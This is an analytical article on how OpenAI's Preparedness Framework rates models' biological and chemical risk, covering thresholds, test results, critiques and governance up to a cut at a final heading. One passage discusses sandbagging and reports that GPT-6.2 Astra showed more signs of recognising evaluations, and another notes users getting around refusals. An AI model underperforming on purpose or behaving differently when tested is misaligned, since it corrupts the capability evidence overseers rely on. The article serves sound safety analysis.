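# OpenAI's Critical-tier biological and chemical determinations under its Preparedness Framework

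## How OpenAI decides what capability level a model has reached

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written policy for measuring whether its AI models could help cause a catastrophe, and for deciding what safeguards those models need. The first version, the Beta, dates from 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents. Version 2 replaced it on 15 April 2025. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research). Each area has two levels, High and Critical. One question is whether any OpenAI model has reached Critical in biology and chemistry, and how anyone would know.

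By OpenAI's own account, none of its models has reached the Critical threshold in biology and chemistry. Its most recent flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026 with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety documents, reported that both models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold only in cybersecurity. These ratings are OpenAI's judgments of its own models, and outsiders have limited means of checking them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the two models deserve a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

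The policy behind these ratings is changing. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and published a second document that applies parts of it to new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. The November ratings still use the High and Critical levels.

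### Severe harm and the two levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high and handles lesser harms through its other safety policies.

A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can finish creating a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right tools and equipment. In general, a High model makes an existing danger more likely, while a Critical model introduces a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must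 also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

### From threat model to test scores

OpenAI begins the procedure well before any particular model exists by building a threat model, which describes who might do what with an AI system's help and how severe the resulting harm would be. It draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. It then derives the capability thresholds from the threat model.

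OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is an identifiable causal path from it to severe harm, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be out of reach with existing tools (OpenAI's example is those of 2021), and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The measurement condition is part of why Version 2 moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked areas, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Biology stayed in, which committed OpenAI to the view that tests can measure the danger reasonably well.

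Testing under the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. It also covers older models whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when OpenAI publishes their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A smaller model derived from one below the High capability level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe it has become much more capable.

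Every covered model then goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that use a proxy for the capability in question. For example, questions about troubleshooting laboratory work serve as a proxy for the much broader question of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Specialists in the field wrote the biological tests, which cover five stages from the first idea to the release of an agent. Some tests measure how useful the model's information would be, and others measure how well it works with relevant tools. OpenAI wants automated tests because it releases models too often to run long human studies on each one.

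Each scalable evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI picks in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. The company says it wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), but it gives no figures for either. The framework doesn't include the tests or their thresholds, as ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Readers have to look for the thresholds in the documents that OpenAI publishes with each model. The framework also has no formula for turning a set of scores into a level.

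OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how a reader interprets them, such as a flaw in a test.

### The Safety Advisory Group's review

The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI's own leaders from several parts of the company. The group also approves the threat models, and it settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model at all. OpenAI lists three things that SAG can do with a report:

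- It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend the safeguards that go with that level.
- It can determine that the model has not crossed it. If the scalable evaluations stayed below their indicative thresholds, SAG may stop there and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive, if it needs more evidence before making a recommendation.

OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the threshold does not settle it. But a score below the threshold can be enough to conclude that the model has not reached the level. A miss at the automated stage is therefore more serious than a false alarm, because it may never be investigated further, while a false alarm leads to more work.

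Deep dives are slower studies that check whether the automated tests are measuring the right thing. They can include red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, consultations with experts, and work by outside evaluators. The most expensive kind is the wet lab study, in which people do laboratory work with a model's help. Deep dives are not compulsory, even for a model whose scores suggest that it is near Critical, and SAG decides when to ask for one. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

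OpenAI has so far announced a Critical rating only in cybersecurity, and that case gives some idea of how it evaluates models that might reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company gathered more evidence after a first assessment that its GPT-6 Astra model might be Critical. It also says that the final evaluation combined public and private automated benchmarks with assessments by experts.

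OpenAI has also made decisions that do not quite match any of the three outcomes. It decided to "treat" gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High in biology and chemistry, as it had already done with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI uses the same verb for three more models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards, which OpenAI can do as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model has the capability. The closest provision in the framework is a commitment to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI used firmer wording for GPT-6.2, saying in the passage thezvi quotes that it had "determined" that both models meet the threshold.

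### Who makes the final decision

SAG makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, so that the group cannot hold up a release by delay. The same leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

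The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees them. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. This is the only check in the procedure that does not depend on the chief executive's agreement, but the board is not required to approve each determination.

Two reports from 2026 raise questions about how closely OpenAI follows this scheme in practice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the story and says the team remains. SAG is separate from that team, but it depends on others for the evidence it reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that determinations about whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage from training to release "may be reviewed" with SAG. Under version 2, SAG assesses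 whether protections are sufficient for every covered deployment, so the phrase could be loose drafting or could describe a lighter process.

The public sees the outcome in a system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, along with information on safeguards if the model is beyond High. It reserves the right to redact or summarise for safety and to protect intellectual property. Employees, but not outsiders, have the right to ask for a summary of the results and of SAG's recommendation. The cards have become easier to use in one respect, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the biology tests that bear on High and those that bear on Critical under separate headings, so readers can see which results OpenAI counts towards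 which level.

### Why a test score is a minimum

A test shows only what the testers got a model to do, and someone else may get it to do more. In the framework, OpenAI says it tries to match what a capable adversary could achieve through elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It runs the model at its most powerful settings and gives it the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testing should also allow for an adversary who trains the model further.

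OpenAI trains its public models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a question gets no marks for it even if it could have answered correctly. A low score could mean that the model lacks the capability or that it refused to answer. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, commonly called a helpful-only model, which may have to be a separate variant. It also tests this version because users sometimes get around refusals and gain access to the underlying capability.

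SecureBio, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risk, took a similar approach when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. One early variant rarely refused misuse requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Refusal behaviour can evidently change within weeks and is weak evidence of what a model can do. SecureBio found mixed changes in capability from earlier models and no distinct increase. It had a short time for a study of this kind, getting access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

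Even with good elicitation, OpenAI treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Elicitation methods keep improving after a model's release, and a model that fails a task one month may manage it later with better scaffolding. A high score on a sound test is therefore fairly direct evidence that a capability is present, while a low score shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not find it. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but gives no margin or rule for doing so. The uncertainty matters most for a judgment that a model is not Critical, because that judgment relies on tests not having found a capability.

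A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it will either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Infobae reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. thezvi suspects that this lowered its biology scores, but he is inferring this from mixed results and offers no direct proof.

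### Novices, experts, known and novel threats

The two levels in biology depend on who is getting the help and what they are trying to make. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes people with no training. The model's help has to be meaningful compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Specialists call the extra ability that a model adds "uplift".

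OpenAI does not define "expert". The word could cover a recent doctoral graduate or the head of a specialised laboratory, and the threshold means something different in each case. The more a person can already do alone, the harder it is to show that the model *enabled* the result. The expert threshold also lacks the explicit baseline that the novice threshold has, although the general rule that a tracked danger must not be possible with older tools partly supplies one.

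A known threat is one that already exists and that an attacker could try to reproduce, while a novel threat has no ready precedent. The framework does not specify how much an agent must differ from existing ones to count as novel, so a modified version of a known agent could presumably count as either. The distinction matters less for a model that works without human intervention, because Critical then covers regulated biological threats as well as novel ones.

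OpenAI illustrates "highly dangerous" by comparison to a novel "CDC Class A" agent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) itself uses the term Category A, for the highest-priority group in its classification of possible bioterrorism agents. That group consists of known agents, so a "novel" one must mean a new agent of comparable severity. OpenAI describes this severity as high mortality and ease of transmission, and puts the possible toll at millions of deaths, far above the thousands that count as severe harm.

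### Biological tests as a measure of chemical capability

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, at both the High and Critical levels. It does this because biological threats can be more severe than chemical ones. It still commits to building safeguards against both.

The system cards show this effect. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life science research, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Their titles cover topics such as virology troubleshooting and protein function, and none mentions chemical weapons. The card does include medicinal chemistry, but among the tests of beneficial capability.

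Testing biology first is a reasonable use of limited testing effort, since an infectious agent can spread far beyond its first victims and a chemical one generally cannot. But this difference in severity doesn't show that a model's skill in chemistry keeps pace with its skill in biology, and OpenAI offers no evidence in the framework that it does. A model could in principle give a novice substantial help with a known chemical threat, which would make it High by definition, while its biology scores stayed below the High threshold.

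## December 2023 to early 2025: the first Critical tier and o1's Medium rating

OpenAI's framework has included a Critical level since its first version, but that version defined the level more broadly than OpenAI does now. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grouped biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear ones in a single category, CBRN, and set four ratings: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model rated Low was about as useful to an attacker as a textbook or a search engine. OpenAI called its thresholds above Low "speculative" and expected to revise them.

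### Medium, High and Critical in the Beta

OpenAI defined the three upper levels by who the model helps, what kind of threat they can create, and how much the model contributes. A model could reach High by meeting either of two conditions, and Critical by meeting any one of three.

| Level | Who | What threat | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" | "a known CBRN threat" | gives "meaningfully improved assistance" |
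| High, first condition | "an expert" | "a novel threat vector" | "enables" its development |
| High, second condition | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | "a CBRN threat" | gives "meaningfully improved assistance" |
| Critical, first condition | "an expert" | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | "enables" its development |
| Critical, second condition | "anyone" | "a known CBRN threat" | gives "meaningfully improved assistance" |
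| Critical, third condition | nobody, once someone has connected the model to tools and equipment | "a regulated or novel CBRN threat" | completes "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" |

OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training. The second Critical condition did not require even basic training, and OpenAI dropped that condition in April 2025.

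OpenAI gave a separate reason for each Critical condition: a severe new agent could kill many people, helping anyone at all would make these weapons as accessible as possible, and automation would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale. OpenAI placed weaker novel threats at High because it saw them as an early sign of catastrophic ones, for which vaccines and other defences might be poor or missing.

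In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi doubted that High and Critical were really different levels. He expected that a model able to help an expert make one novel threat could also help a dedicated expert make a highly dangerous one. He gave no evidence for this, and it depends on whether designing a weak new agent takes the same skills as designing a severe one. He also guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory course in six months with GPT-4's help, which would leave little difference between "anyone" and "anyone with basic training". He saw only full automation as a clearly separate step.

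### Scores before and after mitigation

Each model was to have two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI would test the most dangerous versions of the model it knew how to make, including ones fine-tuned for the misuse in question and without safeguards. It would then run the same evaluations with safeguards in place to get the post-mitigation score. The Beta called for repeated testing before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

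OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. If a model's pre-mitigation score was High, OpenAI also had to harden its security against theft of the model. OpenAI could in principle keep training a model with a Critical pre-mitigation score, provided that safeguards brought its post-mitigation score down to High. It also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

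thezvi objected that a company which stops only when a model reaches Critical has already created a Critical model. The Beta partly meets this objection, because the development rule also applied to models that OpenAI forecast would reach Critical, and the safeguards had to be ready by the time they did. How much protection this gave depended on the quality of the forecasts.

For the models of 2024, the boundary with practical consequences was the one between Medium and High.

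### The GPT-4 study

The Beta included a mock scorecard with invented results. One of its sample tests compared biologists and undergraduates who had only a search engine with others who also had GPT. Six weeks later, OpenAI published a real study of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its 100 participants were biology experts and students. One group used only the internet, the other also had GPT-4, and OpenAI compared how accurately the two groups answered questions about creating a biological threat.

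GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and OpenAI said the difference was too small to be conclusive. The study divided 100 people by background and by access to the model, so each comparison had only about 25 people per group and could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured how well people answered questions, not whether they could succeed in a laboratory.

This was still the most direct kind of evidence on uplift because it compared people with and without the model. Most of the tests OpenAI used for its next models measured the model alone.

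### How OpenAI tested o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, in September 2024. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of that month gives both a Medium rating for CBRN. The Safety Advisory Group set the post-mitigation rating at the same level as the pre-mitigation one "to err on the side of caution". This did not restrict deployment, since OpenAI could deploy a Medium model anyway.

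The long-form biorisk questions cover all five stages of making a biological threat, from ideation to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview did well on the four physical stages, often far better than the older GPT-4o, but poorly on ideation. OpenAI also used this version as the automatic marker, so the model marked its own answers. The company checked the marking against a biosecurity expert's.

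OpenAI then had 44 biology experts compare models' answers to these questions with answers by human experts. The human answers were drawn from the three best that experts with internet access had produced in an earlier evaluation. The judges preferred o1-preview's answers in 72% of comparisons for accuracy and in 74% for how easily someone could carry them out in a laboratory. They rated only the written answers, and nobody tested the procedures.

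In a smaller exercise that OpenAI calls expert probing, six biologists spent a week working on the questions with help from o1-preview. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. The biologists also reported that it invented citations and had trouble with very long protocols. OpenAI said it wanted to see how well experts perform with and without the model, but it published only their opinions and no scores for either condition.

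Three multiple-choice tests stood in for laboratory skill:

- ProtocolQA, made by the research organisation FutureHouse, has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols into which the question-writers have put errors. The model has to choose the correction. The final version of o1-preview scored 81%, and GPT-4o scored 57%.
- Cloning Scenarios, also from FutureHouse, has 33 questions about planning work with pieces of DNA. o1-preview scored about 39%, the same as GPT-4o.
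- The tacit knowledge and troubleshooting test, written with Gryphon Scientific, covers practical know-how that outsiders would struggle to find. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. o1-preview scored 69% before mitigation, and GPT-4o scored 67%.

The last group of tests checked whether a model could act as a laboratory assistant at a computer, using biological design software and online services. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this work.

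OpenAI said it rated the models Medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is the definition of Medium. It said the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also said the models did not enable non-experts to create a threat, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

The third sentence gives the reason the models were not rated High, but that reason differs somewhat from the test in the threshold. To be rated High, a model had to give a person with basic training enough help to succeed. It could do that by coaching the person through the work and explaining what had gone wrong, without doing the hands-on work itself.

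### Righetti's criticism

Luca Righetti, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, made the most detailed case against this conclusion in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (November 2024). OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before it had results, so the claim about novices rested on the three multiple-choice tests. According to Righetti, such a test supports the claim if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. He did not think any of the three met both conditions.

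ProtocolQA is probably easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been evidence that o1-preview would struggle with such work. But the model scored 81%, slightly above the 79% or so that FutureHouse had found for human experts with access to Google. OpenAI did not mention this comparison. It gave no expert score for the tacit knowledge test, so a result of 69% could be well below an expert's or equal to it. Questions in other difficult benchmarks often have wrong or disputed answers, which lowers the best score anyone can reach.

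Experts clearly outscored o1-preview only on Cloning Scenarios, by 60% to 39%, where guessing would give 20%. This is the hardest of the three tests, and FutureHouse designed it to measure help for professional biologists. A model could fail it and still be useful to a novice, particularly since some threats involve no cloning. Righetti also found it odd that four of the five models scored exactly 39.4%, which is 13 correct answers on the 33 questions that OpenAI describes. Each question is worth about three percentage points, so identical scores are less surprising than they seem.

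He also thought a model working with a person might do much better than either alone. In OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-4o, novices answered 20–30% of long-form biology questions correctly with the internet and 50–70% with the model's help. GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero on what seems to have been the same kind of test. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it didn't, scores for a model alone can badly understate how much it helps a person. Better tools might also have raised o1-preview's scores, though the US AI Safety Institute gave it DNA software and saw no clear effect on the cloning test.

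Righetti said he could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview was High, and he doubted that OpenAI could. He credited the company with publishing enough to make the criticism possible. OpenAI did not reply in the discussion under his post.

His argument seems right about September 2024. The model matched experts on one of the three proxies, the one most like troubleshooting for a novice. The best defence of the rating is that multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of ability at a bench, but that is a reason to distrust the tests whether they suggest high or low risk, and OpenAI had called them an "early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks".

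### The harder tests for o1

The full o1 model followed in December 2024 with a second card under the same title. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) keeps the Medium rating and repeats the reasons for it almost word for word, but the evidence is better. OpenAI left out Cloning Scenarios, published expert scores for the tacit knowledge test, and changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to short written answers, which are harder. It also had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience take this new version. These changes address several of Righetti's complaints, although OpenAI did not present them as a response to him.

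It also added two troubleshooting tests. One is a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio that combine text with images. The other, BioLP-Bench, resembles the written version of ProtocolQA.

| Test | o1 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions, judged against an expert's answer | preferred in 75% of comparisons for accuracy, 69% for understanding, 80% for ease of execution | 50% would be parity |
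| Virology troubleshooting | 59% | above the average human score |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | below both human scores | 57% for the experts' consensus, 42% for the median expert |
| BioLP-Bench | 33–34% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | between the two human scores | 80% for the experts' consensus, 57% for the median expert |

o1 was better than experts at writing out information, and worse than they were at finding faults in a protocol without a list of options. This fits OpenAI's view that the model helped most with planning. The written ProtocolQA is the strongest single piece of evidence for keeping o1 below High, because o1 scored below even the median expert. The BioLP-Bench gap is too small to carry much weight, and on tacit knowledge o1 beat the typical expert.

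Even the two similar tests did not agree well. BioLP-Bench's creator, commenting under Righetti's post, pointed out that GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench. He said nobody knew why two models with similar ProtocolQA scores differed so much on BioLP-Bench. He added that his human baseline came from graduate students, while ProtocolQA's came from PhD-level scientists, so the expert scores may not be comparable either.

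### Whether anyone tested o1 for Critical

A Medium rating implies that a model is not Critical. OpenAI published no other argument that o1-preview was below Critical. It labelled no test as bearing on Critical and did not discuss that level in its biological findings. OpenAI published more of an argument for o1, but it covered the three Critical conditions unevenly.

OpenAI tested the first condition, an expert making a highly dangerous novel threat, almost directly. It worked with biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences. The experts designed scenarios to see whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help create novel chemical or biological threats, and rated the results against the framework's levels. Of 34 scenarios, they rated 22 Medium, 12 Low, and none High or Critical. OpenAI says the experts found o1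 effective at summarising published work on novel threats, but saw no significant uplift in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

This explicitly rules out Critical in a limited sense, since the raters could have chosen that level and did not. It also bears on High, because under the Beta a model qualified for that level if it enabled an expert to make any novel threat. But OpenAI did not say how many experts took part, and it described no comparison group working without the model. The result is therefore expert opinion about what o1 added. OpenAI did not mention the exercise when it summarized its reasons for the Medium rating.

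OpenAI ruled out the second condition, help to anyone at all, only by implication. It reported no study of untrained people using o1. If a model cannot enable someone with an introductory biology course to make a known threat, it presumably cannot enable someone with no training, who needs more help. The inference is sound, but it depends on how strong the case is for keeping o1 out of High.

The evidence on automation came from three laboratory-assistant tasks. The pre-mitigation o1 succeeded in 83% of attempts at looking up a published genetic sequence but never completed the other two tasks, one of which was placing an order with a supplier. Each task is a single step in a much longer process, so repeated failure does count against full automation. However, the results were erratic. With the same web browser, GPT-4 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model, completed the ordering task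 every time, as did o1-mini, while o1 always failed. On the sequence task, o1-preview succeeded every time with its safeguards and never without them. These differences suggest that the software around the model, and perhaps refusals, affected the scores at least as much as ability did.

OpenAI applied the same four levels to nuclear and radiological weapons and described how it reviewed those ratings. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation o1 and initially rated four of them High. OpenAI sent any conversation rated High or above to additional experts, who lowered all four to Medium or Low. It doesn't mention reviewing conversations initially rated Low or Medium, and without such a review, the process could correct false alarms but not missed risks. OpenAI used the same process for o3-mini a few weeks later, and reviewers lowered all eight initial High ratings.

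### The warnings of early 2025

The next two system cards also gave Medium ratings, but with growing reservations. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, covers a smaller reasoning model. It repeats the earlier explanation that creating a threat takes laboratory skills the models cannot replace, but changes the wording to "cannot yet replace". With a browser, the pre-mitigation o3-mini completed two of the three laboratory-assistant tasks in 92% of attempts, and OpenAI now said only that models could not yet "fully" automate this kind of work.

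o3-mini reached the expert average on BioLP-Bench. The long-form questions were by then close to saturation, meaning that models did so well on them that they could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI reported that o3-mini had either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20% on each of the four physical stages. The form of that statement suggests an indicative threshold, although OpenAI didn't call it one.

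On the written version of ProtocolQA, o3-mini still scored far below the median expert's 42%, with 18% without safeguards and 23% with them. The higher score with safeguards is strange, since the version without them is supposed to show the model's full ability. OpenAI also gave the experts' consensus score as 54%, without explaining why the o1 card had given 57% for what appears to be the same 19 scientists.

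In February 2025 OpenAI published the *Deep research System Card*, which covers a system that browses the web at length and writes reports on what it finds. The card rates this system Medium as well, but its summary omits the earlier statement that models do not enable non-experts. Instead, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future. It said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests, and urged others to prepare too, for example by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to a threat.

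The scores behind this warning were somewhat higher than o1's. The pre-mitigation model scored above 20% on every stage of the long-form questions, including ideation, where o1 had done poorly. With browsing, it scored 62% on the virology questions, against o1's 59%. A model that can browse may find a test's answers online, but OpenAI said this could not have happened with the virology set. With its safeguards on, deep research refused the long-form questions on the physical stages and scored zero.

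A Medium rating with a forecast of High was awkward under the Beta, which required action when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach High. OpenAI's forecast was about future models, so it did not stop the release of deep research. The forecast was slightly early for the next models, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI judged to be below High in April 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July.

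OpenAI was also publishing less evidence on the Critical tier. It listed the expert exercise on novel threats among the tests in the o3-mini card but gave no result. For deep research, it listed six biological and chemical tests of knowledge, planning or troubleshooting. None measured whether the system could help an expert design a new threat, or whether it could carry out laboratory work through other tools.

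## April 2025: new thresholds, and o3 judged below High

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The next day it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which were the first it judged under the new rules.

Until then, every rating had rested on what the models could not do. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that these limitations had given it confidence that the models were safe to release. It expected this to change soon because its systems were getting close to doing new science. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the revision, says safety will increasingly depend on safeguards and describes the two remaining levels as "clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

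### The thresholds compared

Version 2 narrows the Beta's CBRN category to biological and chemical threats. The table lists each condition and the level it led to in each version.

| Who the model helps | To make what | Compared with what | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field | A known threat | Existing resources, by implication | Medium | No level |
| People with basic training | Beta: any CBRN threat. Version 2: a known biological or chemical threat | Beta: existing resources, by implication. Version 2: unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | High | High |
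| An expert | Any novel threat | Not stated | High | No level |
| An expert | A highly dangerous novel threat | Not stated | Critical | Critical |
| Anyone, even with no training | A known threat | Existing resources, by implication | Critical | No separate condition |
| Nobody, because the model does the work through tools and equipment | Beta: a regulated or novel CBRN threat. Version 2: a regulated or novel biological threat | Not stated | Critical | Critical |

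The only High condition left is the one about people with a little training. The Beta gave an introductory biology course as an example of that training. OpenAI now refers to "a basic relevant technical background" without giving an example, so it is hard to tell whether the two versions mean the same people. Neither version specifies how many such people have to succeed, so the wording covers a model that helps one novice in a thousand make a working weapon as well as one that helps most of them do so.

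The new baseline makes High stricter in one respect. To reach High in the Beta, a model had to give "meaningfully improved" help, but OpenAI did not specify the baseline. The definition of Low suggests textbooks and search engines, but "existing resources" soon come to include last year's AI models. A company could compare each model with the one before, find a small improvement every time, and never reach High. The new baseline is the tools of 2021, which predate ChatGPT, so it does not change as new models are released. But it is harder to test against, because a control group would have to work without the AI features that search engines now have.

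The two remaining ways for a model to reach Critical are helping experts with a highly dangerous novel threat (the expert route) and making a biological threat without human intervention (the automation route). OpenAI barely changed the wording of the expert route. In the automation route, it replaced "CBRN" with "biological", which removed chemical threats as well as radiological and nuclear ones.

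OpenAI did not explain most of these changes. Its change log has twelve entries, one of which covers the removal of nuclear and radiological threats. None covers the lost conditions about untrained people and about experts and novel threats, or the narrower automation route. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warned that the log was incomplete. He still approved of the new biological and chemical thresholds, which he thought OpenAI had "strengthened" and which made more sense to him than the old ones. The new thresholds are clearer, and the fixed baseline is an improvement, but they cover fewer kinds of dangerous model.

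Part of the change follows from version 2's general distinction between existing dangers (High) and new ones (Critical). A known agent is an existing danger however many people can make it, which would explain why help to untrained people stopped being Critical. The distinction does not explain the change to the automation route, because automating the production of a known, regulated biological agent is still Critical, and nothing in the definitions suggests that a chemical agent of comparable severity should be treated differently.

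### Four hypothetical models

| What the model can do | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enable an untrained person to make a known biological agent | Critical | High |
| Enable an expert to make a novel but less dangerous agent | High | Below High |
| Complete the synthesis of a regulated chemical weapon without human intervention | Critical | Probably High |
| Enable someone with basic training to make a radiological device | High | No level |

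Version 2 defines High in terms of people with a basic background, but a model that can get a complete beginner through the work can presumably do the same for them, so by inference it is High. OpenAI made such a model Critical in the Beta because of a concern about accessibility, which is as valid for known agents as for new ones. The best argument for the change is that the old Critical condition was barely distinguishable from High. If thezvi was right that GPT-4 could bring basic training within reach of billions of people, almost any model that met the Beta's High condition for people with basic training would soon have been Critical as well.

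Version 2 no longer rates a model just for helping an expert with a weaker novel agent, so that early warning is lost. A general-purpose chatbot with this ability would probably still be rated High, because it could also help novices with known threats. A specialised design tool might be useless to a novice and so go unrated.

If an expert created a new agent that could kill ten thousand people, it would cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition. But it might fall short of Critical, because it would be far less deadly than the novel Class A agent that OpenAI gives as a comparison. That comparison is only an example, so OpenAI could choose to count the smaller threat, but the text does not require it to.

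For chemistry, the level depends on what the model makes. A model that automates harmless chemistry reaches no level in either version. If it makes a regulated weapon, it meets the Beta's automation condition but not version 2's. It is probably still High, since it would do the hard part for any novice with the equipment. If the weapon were new and severe enough, the expert route might apply, because its wording is not limited to biology. But OpenAI could miss the capability, because it relies on biological tests as indicators for the whole category.

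The Beta rated help with a radiological device Medium for an expert, High for someone with basic training, and Critical for anyone at all. Version 2 puts nuclear and radiological capabilities among its Research Categories, areas that OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. For these, it suggests heightening safeguards and considering further steps in consultation with the US government.

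OpenAI justified this move by citing the problem of classified information and the large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. Both arguments are about nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls radiological weapons "related but distinct" and gives no separate reason why it cannot measure how much its models help with them. Yet it had asked specialists to rate o1 and o3-mini on both kinds of threat only a few months earlier.

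thezvi accepted the move, since he considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats. He objected to the principle behind it. If a risk is hard to quantify, he would have OpenAI track it anyway and make a qualitative judgment, treating a model as High if it suspects that the capability is there. The four threats still appear together elsewhere in OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for California and EU law, has "CBRN" as one of its risk tiers.

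### What follows from a rating

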